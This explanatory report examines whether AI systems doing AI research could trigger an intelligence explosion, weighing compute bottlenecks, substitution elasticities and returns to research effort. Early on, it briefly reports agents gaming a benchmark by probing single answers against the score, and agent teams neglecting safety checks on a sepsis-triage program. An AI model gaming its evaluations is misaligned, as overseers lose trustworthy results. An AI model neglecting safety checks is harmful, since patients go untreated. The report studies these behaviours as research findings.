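Parallel attempts help in mathematics because only one has to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one will succeed 63% of the time with 1,000 attempts and almost every time with 10,000. Attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent, so the real odds would be worse, but failed attempts do no harm as long as someone can recognise a correct proof. GPT-6 Astra needed only 17 hours to write a version of the fluid-flow proof that a computer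 could check line by line.

There is no such check for most ideas in AI research, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Anthropic tried one of the nine agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. This test covered one method with a simple way of scoring, so it is weak evidence against the whole approach. But the score of the agents' top method had also dropped from 0.97 on the original task to 0.47 on a programming task, and Anthropic concluded that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

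They also exploited the test. Some worked out the right answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. A workforce of a million would search for flaws in its tests as thoroughly as it would for better training methods, and people would have far more results to inspect.

Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has one objective score. In a follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic again used problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works, and contrasted them with problems where human judges could miss an automated researcher's errors. Much of AI research is of the second kind, because somebody has to judge which results matter and what to try next. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on two commercial systems. On one of them, agents made more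 than 150 rounds of changes and established that two goals conflicted under the existing design. A person then found a way around the conflict. More agents would have identified the conflict sooner, but they might not have found a way around it.

Research results also have to work together. A proof can stand alone, but a new AI model combines changes from many people, and a fault may lie between two people's tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents can be worse at catching such faults in a team than alone. They gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost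 to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide whether to put patients' lives or the budget first.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Agents on teams kept to their own parts of the job and left responsibility for the whole program to others.

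Better models did not reliably close the gap. On a second job, building a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. The three differences explained less of the gap on this job. Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not consistently help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

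Srinivasan's group measured safety, not the pace of research, but the same habit could spoil experiments. If one agent prepares the training data and another prepares the test, they might not check whether any questions appear in both. Any overlap could make the method being tested look better than it is, and thousands of other agents might build on it before anyone noticed.

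## How compute for experiments limits the speed-up

Even AI researchers who coordinated perfectly would have to test their ideas, and their experiments would need the same chips that they run on. If a company doubled its AI workforce without getting more chips, it would have fewer left for experiments. Hiring human researchers takes money that could be spent on experiments, but it doesn't use up chips.

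Experiments already take a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about 10% of which paid for the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models the companies never released. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on how much research compute is now used to run AI researchers.

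### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to their present amounts, so output starts at 1. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.

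If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output. At 0.5, research behaves like a project that spends half its time on people's work and half on waiting for experiments. Doing people's work a thousand times faster removes nearly all of the first half, so the project goes almost twice as fast, but extra labour can never more than double its speed. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

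The table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold and experiment compute stays the same. It leaves out the losses from duplicated work and poor coordination.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

The best way to divide the chips also depends on σ. Suppose the company in the table takes a tenth of its chips away from experiments and uses them to double its AI workforce. If σ is 2, output nearly doubles, from 266 to 521. If σ is 1, it rises from 32 to 42. If σ is 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.8, because losing the compute for experiments lowers output more than the extra researchers raise it. A company in that position would use most of its chips for experiments and have a far smaller workforce than its chips could run. Dean's guess that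 the company in *AI 2027* would use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers fits a fairly low σ.

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of what leading AI companies spend on research. With a weight of two thirds on compute, one third on labour, and a σ of 1, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by 10, compared with 32 under equal weights.

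Most published values of σ come from other parts of the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from general estimates of how capital and labour substitute for each other. With equal weights, such values would cap the research speed-up at two to four times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and, partly for simplicity, treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, which means that extra researchers would add nothing.

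In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Tom Davidson argues against applying these numbers to AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Davidson also finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could save compute in so many ways.

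Davidson therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1, and thinks the exact value would matter little until labour had grown far more than a thousandfold. But in the table, a thousandfold increase already gives a speed-up of 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1.

### An estimate from AI companies' own spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with fewer than 30 observations in all. They compared how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed:

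log(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using ten times as much compute per researcher, σ is 1, and compute takes the same share of the budget as before. If they use 100 times as much, σ is 2. If they hardly change the amount of compute per researcher, σ is near zero.

The inputs involved a lot of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a data company that does not separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rent each company's cloud provider charged for the chips the company was probably using.

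Research compute was the roughest estimate. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, taking a third of the total training compute of its notable models. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 on other research for every $1 on final training runs in 2024. Much of what The Information counted as training may have been experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

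In the baseline model, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, according to the table, AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without more chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The input is then the number of such experiments the company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train a frontier model. They estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

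The result reverses because experiments became cheaper in one model and more expensive in the other. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while frontier training runs grow to need 100 times as many calculations. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that is always 1% as large as the frontier training run costs ten times as much. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If experiments were getting cheaper, companies were switching to them from labour, so compute and labour are substitutes. They are complements if experiments were getting more expensive, because companies were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

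The baseline is open to doubt on statistical grounds, because allowing for the size of frontier models lowered σ from 2.58 to roughly zero. If the baseline described research correctly, σ should have stayed about the same. The baseline was also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices in another way, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this as similar to the main result, but the main result is above 1 and 0.89 is below it, which means compute eventually sets a limit.

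The model with frontier experiments has its own weakness, which is that its estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

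A company could largely settle how much compute limits research progress by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to make this cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

### What AI researchers expect

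The closest thing to such a survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would get additional compute to run the copies.

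Most of the five named the time and compute that experiments take as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips. Their estimates of the overall speed-up nonetheless varied widely:

| Researcher | Progress over the next few years | Progress over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 (1.5 times as fast) | 30 years' worth in 10 (3 times) |
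| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 (3.3 times) | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 60 years' worth in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 (about 3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 (3 times) | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times faster, but only one of the five researchers gave a figure above 10. All five expected less than the 30-fold speed-up that 900 times as much labour would produce with equal weights and a σ of 1. Speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to σ values of 0.5 and 0.93. Limited compute may not explain the whole shortfall. If the parallelisation exponent λ were 0.4, 900 times as many researchers would speed up research only 15-fold, even with unlimited experiments.

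The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and in early 2024 none of them had worked with agents that could run experiments unaided. But they had spent years deciding what to run on a limited number of chips, so their view of the main constraint deserves more weight than their numerical estimates.

Greenblatt and Lifland reach a figure at the top of that range by imagining two companies. One has 10 million H100s for a year. The other has 200,000 H100s for 50 years, which is the same total compute, and 50 times as many staff, all of them world-class. They guess that the second company would make about 20 times as much progress. It has at least 2,500 times as much labour, so even this optimistic guess implies that most of the extra labour would go to waste.

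### Getting more out of the same experiments

Several researchers in the Forethought interviews said that writing the code takes most of the effort in a small experiment, so automated researchers could run many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

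Better algorithms also seem to help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic improvements make the main stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to gains of 16-fold and 3.4-fold. A company that tested everything on small models would miss or undervalue much of the progress.

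AI researchers might get better at predicting how a large model will behave from experiments on small ones. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. This one-time gain would be very large, but in Whitfill and Wu's equations a fixed improvement does not change σ, so compute would still become a limit later. To keep avoiding the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, which they could do only until experiments became too small to learn anything from.

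They could also choose their experiments more carefully. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed most about how much this would help. One thought that dividing people and chips better between projects could make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, while another put the gain at 5%.

Tests with current AI systems suggest modest gains from more thinking between experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then got 1.38 times as much from the same experiment compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect may be zero. The total cost rose by 53%. At those figures, a company able to buy more experiment compute would have done slightly better to spend the money on that.

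Current agents also waste a lot of compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave agents nine research tasks on a simulated chip and found that 52% of the chip's time went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary work, while the chip was idle for the remaining 26%. Eliminating all of this waste would allow at most 1.9 times as many useful experiments. Most companies would gain less, because the study kept only tasks on which agents persistently wasted time.

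For some agents, compute is not yet the limit. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved OpenAI's Codex from older chips to eight H100s, and the average review score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concluded that Codex designed its experiments too poorly to benefit from faster chips. A human-level AI would by definition not have this problem, so it would reach the compute limit sooner.

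### When cheaper training helps

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, and so also the compute needed for experiments on such models. Davidson considers this one of the best replies to the bottleneck argument. If every doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, neither input to research stays fixed.

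More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run if the experiments have to grow along with its best models. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. Better algorithms then halve the compute needed to train a given model. If the company keeps training the same model, it can now run 200 experiments of the same kind. But if it trains a better model with as much compute as before, an experiment at 1% of that training run also uses as much compute as before, and the company can still run only 100.

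A company could stop enlarging its best model for a while and use each saving for more experiments and more AI researchers. Competitors might overtake it in the meantime, and what it learned might not apply to the larger models it built later.

Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has therefore fallen, but progress has not slowed. Research labour also grew over that period, which makes this evidence less conclusive. At a σ of 0.5, ten times as much labour and half as many experiments would leave research output at 95% of its earlier level.

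A low σ is harder to reconcile with history if the relevant input is ordinary compute. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the Alignment Forum noted that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute. Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple version of the model, but not against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those has changed much less.

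The disagreement is over whether AI research needs experiments that grow with the largest models. If it does, efficiency gains cannot remove the bottleneck while those models keep growing. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, each efficiency gain eases the bottleneck.

### Progress that needs few experiments

Some improvements take little compute to test, such as better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a particular use). One of the Forethought interviewees thought that a shortage of skilled people held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did. Another would assign most of the AI workforce to write high-quality training data for the company's next model.

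In fields where experiments are small, running an AI researcher can cost more than running its experiments. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI researcher improved a system that writes strategies for simulated social dilemmas. The AI researcher accounted for 41% of the running time and most of the cost. A company with many AI researchers would move them towards this kind of work. Davidson argues that compute can stop progress only if it limits every route to better AI, since the company can choose the route that makes the best use of its labour.

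The easy routes may yield only limited gains, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using 50% of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. They also note that if half of a model's training cost comes from a process that AI researchers can improve and half from one they can't, making the first process free only halves the total. The result would be a burst of rapid progress that ends once only the hard-to-reduce costs remain.

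### Waiting for training runs

Some delays would remain even if compute were plentiful. Suppose a company spends three months on research for its next model and then three months training it, a typical length for a training run according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If AI researchers work 30 times as fast, the research takes three days, but the whole cycle shrinks only from six months to a little over three.

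The company can work on the next model while the current one trains, but it can't use the current one as a researcher until the run has finished. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two thirds, the same chips could train the same model in one month instead of three, but the company would give up the better model that three months of training could have produced. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker, so AI researchers might improve in small steps between the long runs.

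Ordinary experiments also cause delays when they have to run one after another. More chips would let the company run many series at once, and AI researchers could shorten each series by catching mistakes early and stopping experiments that were clearly failing.

Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would hold back automated research. In the discussion under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson agrees that they would matter somewhat but doubts that they would prevent a tenfold speed-up. Davidson argues that if they did, other sciences should have reached a point where more research effort was useless, and none has. But those sciences grew slowly enough for people to build faster instruments along the way.

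## The feedback from AI research to a larger workforce

Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can then improve the software further. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all of AI research, the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. A hundredfold increase would take a little over four years at the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But new ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

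In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed the case in which the company gets no new chips. A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already taken over all AI research, and ask what it would take for progress to keep accelerating.

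### When progress speeds itself up

Most analyses of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. λ is the parallelisation exponent, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of progress:

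growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the research team stays the same size, each doubling of A divides A's growth rate by 2^β. With a β of 1, a team that improved its software by 10% a month would improve it by only 5% a month once the software was twice as good. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people.

A company with AI researchers doesn't need to hire. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, then E = k × A, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

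growth rate of A = k^λ × A^λ ÷ A^β = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r = λ ÷ β > 1 and call r the returns to research effort. Progress continues at a steady percentage rate if r is 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.6. When the software doubles in quality, twice as many researchers do 1.74 times as much useful work, but ideas become 1.41 times as hard to find. Progress is then 1.23 times as fast. If β were 1, r would be 0.8 and the same doubling would make progress 13% slower.

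The assumption that E grows in proportion to A is exact if A measures how efficiently a model runs. It is much less certain if A measures how efficiently a company can train a model, because more efficient training produces better researchers rather than more of them. The assumption then holds only if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this equivalence potentially questionable, and point out that the existing estimates of r for AI research all use training efficiency.

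Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could work on making the AI smarter if that helped more.

### What past progress implies about r

When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. If every year effort doubled and software became four times as efficient, r would be 2.

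In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published each year in three fields of AI, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. This measure gives more weight to productive researchers, who publish more. They compared the counts with estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r fall between 1.2 and 1.9, but for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

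Tadepalli collected these and other estimates, including one from Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025):

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
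| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The language-model estimate is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion, but it relies on a count of papers about language, which is a poor measure of the work behind language models. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard part of these models that owes much to research on computer vision.

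They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's own spending and staff since late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and training efficiency threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third:

r = log 3 ÷ (⅔ × log 3.7 + ⅓ × log 2.3) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is about half the one based on papers. It leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing resources have grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. Most estimates of r also omit improvements made after the main stage of training, and including those would raise the estimates further.

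### How soon progress would be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each time the software doubles in quality, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the original pace takes about 8.5 doublings:

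log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5

They take the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, from an estimate of how fast training efficiency improves at present. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, the company would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept. It implies that a company with a thousand times as many researchers would progress almost 16,000 times as fast, whereas duplicated work and coordination should keep λ below 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a value above 1 unrealistic. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, which provides little information about λ and β separately, but they hoped the ratio between the two would be more reliable.

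But the ratio doesn't determine the speed. The next table keeps r at 1.39, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and changes λ and β together. It also shows the effect of a slower start, where the first doubling takes 7.6 months, equivalent to the threefold yearly gain in Ho and Whitfill's second estimate.

| λ | β | Software improvement needed | Months, if the first doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if it takes 7.6 |
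|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 130,000-fold | 32 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 900 million-fold | 55 | 92 |

With a λ of 0.7, the loop takes nearly twice as long to reach the tenfold pace, and the software has to improve 130,000-fold rather than 370-fold. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that. If software on a fixed stock of chips could improve no more than 10,000-fold, the loop with a λ of 0.7 would speed up progress at most about sixfold.

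The calculation is also pessimistic because it starts from today's pace. A company that had just replaced a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up at once, even if a shortage of experiments and poor coordination wasted most of the extra labour. If that initial speed-up were fivefold, the first doubling would take 0.9 months instead of 4.5. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace in about two months with a λ of 1.40, or three and a half months with a λ of 0.7.

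A large initial jump in the pace of software progress could matter even if r were below 1. Suppose the first workforce makes progress ten times as fast as today, λ is 0.7 and r is 0.8. Progress then slows, and within four months it is only five times as fast as today. But in the first year the company still makes as much progress as it would in about four and a half years at today's pace. The acceleration continues only if r is above 1, though a company could be far ahead of its rivals before anyone could tell whether r is that high.

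Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of such assumptions, with compute held constant. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would take place within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years or more. A "year" here means a year of overall progress at the recent pace, half of which they attribute to better software and half to more compute. With compute constant, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. They don't expect progress to average 30 times today's speed over a year without a major change in how AI works.

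### Software gains that depended on growing compute

All these estimates of r come from years when companies' compute was growing rapidly. Some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson gives one reason to expect a lower r when a company's supply of chips is fixed. Each time companies got more compute, researchers could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and some gains were easy to find because nobody had searched there before. A company with fixed chips would soon run out of these easy gains. Davidson had already lowered a median estimate of r to about 3 because researchers had more compute for experiments each year, and treated this as a reason to lower it again.

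The effect might be very large. Tadepalli cites an earlier study by Gundlach and others, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and innovations that help equally at every scale contributed only about 2.6. This suggests that past growth in compute made many algorithms look better than they would have on a fixed stock of compute. Progress on fixed chips wouldn't necessarily be limited to innovations that help equally at every scale, because AI researchers could still discover methods suited to the large amount of compute their company already has.

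The need for compute to run experiments also weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and a company increases only its labour, the relevant value is one third of r. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and experiment compute. At a lower elasticity, the loop would eventually stop accelerating whatever the value of r.

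If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, both inputs grow together and r keeps its full value. So the same central estimates imply either an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, which is unsettled.

### Cheaper copies and new abilities

Like a headcount, a single measure of software quality treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. To avoid this, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into many tasks and separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform.

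Efficiency gains alone run into the tasks that still need people. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and research needs all of them in fixed proportions. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can rise only tenfold, because people have to do the remaining tenth, and moving everyone to it puts ten times as many people on those tasks. The limit is higher if extra work on automated tasks can partly replace the rest:

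highest possible research output = present human output × (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, output could rise about sixfold if AI did half the tasks and about 370-fold if it did 90% of them.

Capability gains alone do not enlarge the workforce. If a company employs 1,000 people and has chips that can do the work of 10,000 researchers, it can never have more than 11,000 researchers' worth of labour. When the AI learns to do more tasks, the same number of copies has to cover them.

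Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

efficiency growth ÷ growth in research effort > 1

rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the cost of running AI falls threefold a year with three studies of training efficiency. Together, these sources imply that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The logarithm of the first rate is 1.07 times that of the second, so the condition only just holds.

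No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the capability returns from METR's measurements of task length. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks have the same mix of lengths as METR's, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. Even counting only the growth from software, the capability returns are 3.45.

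All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| both conditions hold | 49% |
| only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

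Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on how fast AI gets cheaper, and estimates of that differ. Roodman found that the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year. After removing the gain from better chips, this rate would raise the efficiency returns to about 2.5, though part of the fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. But Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone. Adding the growth in compute spending, with the weights Ho and Whitfill use, would lower the efficiency returns to 0.8.

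The capability estimate is more doubtful than its high value suggests. It assumes that the time a task takes a person indicates how hard it is for AI, but choosing a good research question may take an expert five minutes and still be difficult to automate. The model also ignores the compute needed for experiments, and its human share of the work shrinks without ever reaching zero. Tadepalli says it is therefore unsuited to the period after full automation, which Eth and Davidson analyse. It better describes the period leading up to full automation, when people still do some of the work and could delay the rest.

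### Delays between rounds

In Jones's equation, every improvement enlarges the workforce as soon as someone finds it. If the calculation by Chan and colleagues continues past 17 months, the doublings become so short that software quality reaches infinity after 19 months. Neither they nor anyone else in this debate believes that would happen. A ceiling like Trammell's on how many researchers can usefully work at once would prevent it.

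Ord studied what happens when each round of the loop takes time. The generation time is the gap between one improved AI system and the next one it helps build. If this time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can fit in any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so software quality can't become infinite in that period, however large the gains.

The feedback could produce infinite growth in a finite time only if the rounds got shorter fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if the rounds took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and the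 computers' speed would stay finite at every date. Ord proves that when rounds shrink fast enough, even tiny improvements per round are sufficient, provided that they add up without limit.

Delays also slow progress long before it would become infinite. Suppose that improvements reach the AI workforce only once every three months, about the length of a large training run, and that the other numbers in the calculation by Chan and colleagues stay the same. After 18 months, progress would be about 2.4 times as fast as at the start, rather than more than ten times. Reaching the tenfold pace would take just over three years.

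Some improvements reach the workforce much faster than that. Ord lists feedback loops that take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself, and others that take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones keep advancing too. The effective delay for a real company would probably be between a few days and the length of a training run.

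Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI would first progress at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over the work, each round of improvement would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would settle at a new, much faster steady rate, then level off as the software approached its limits. Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he thinks that even without one, a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous enough, since it would produce ten years of progress every year.

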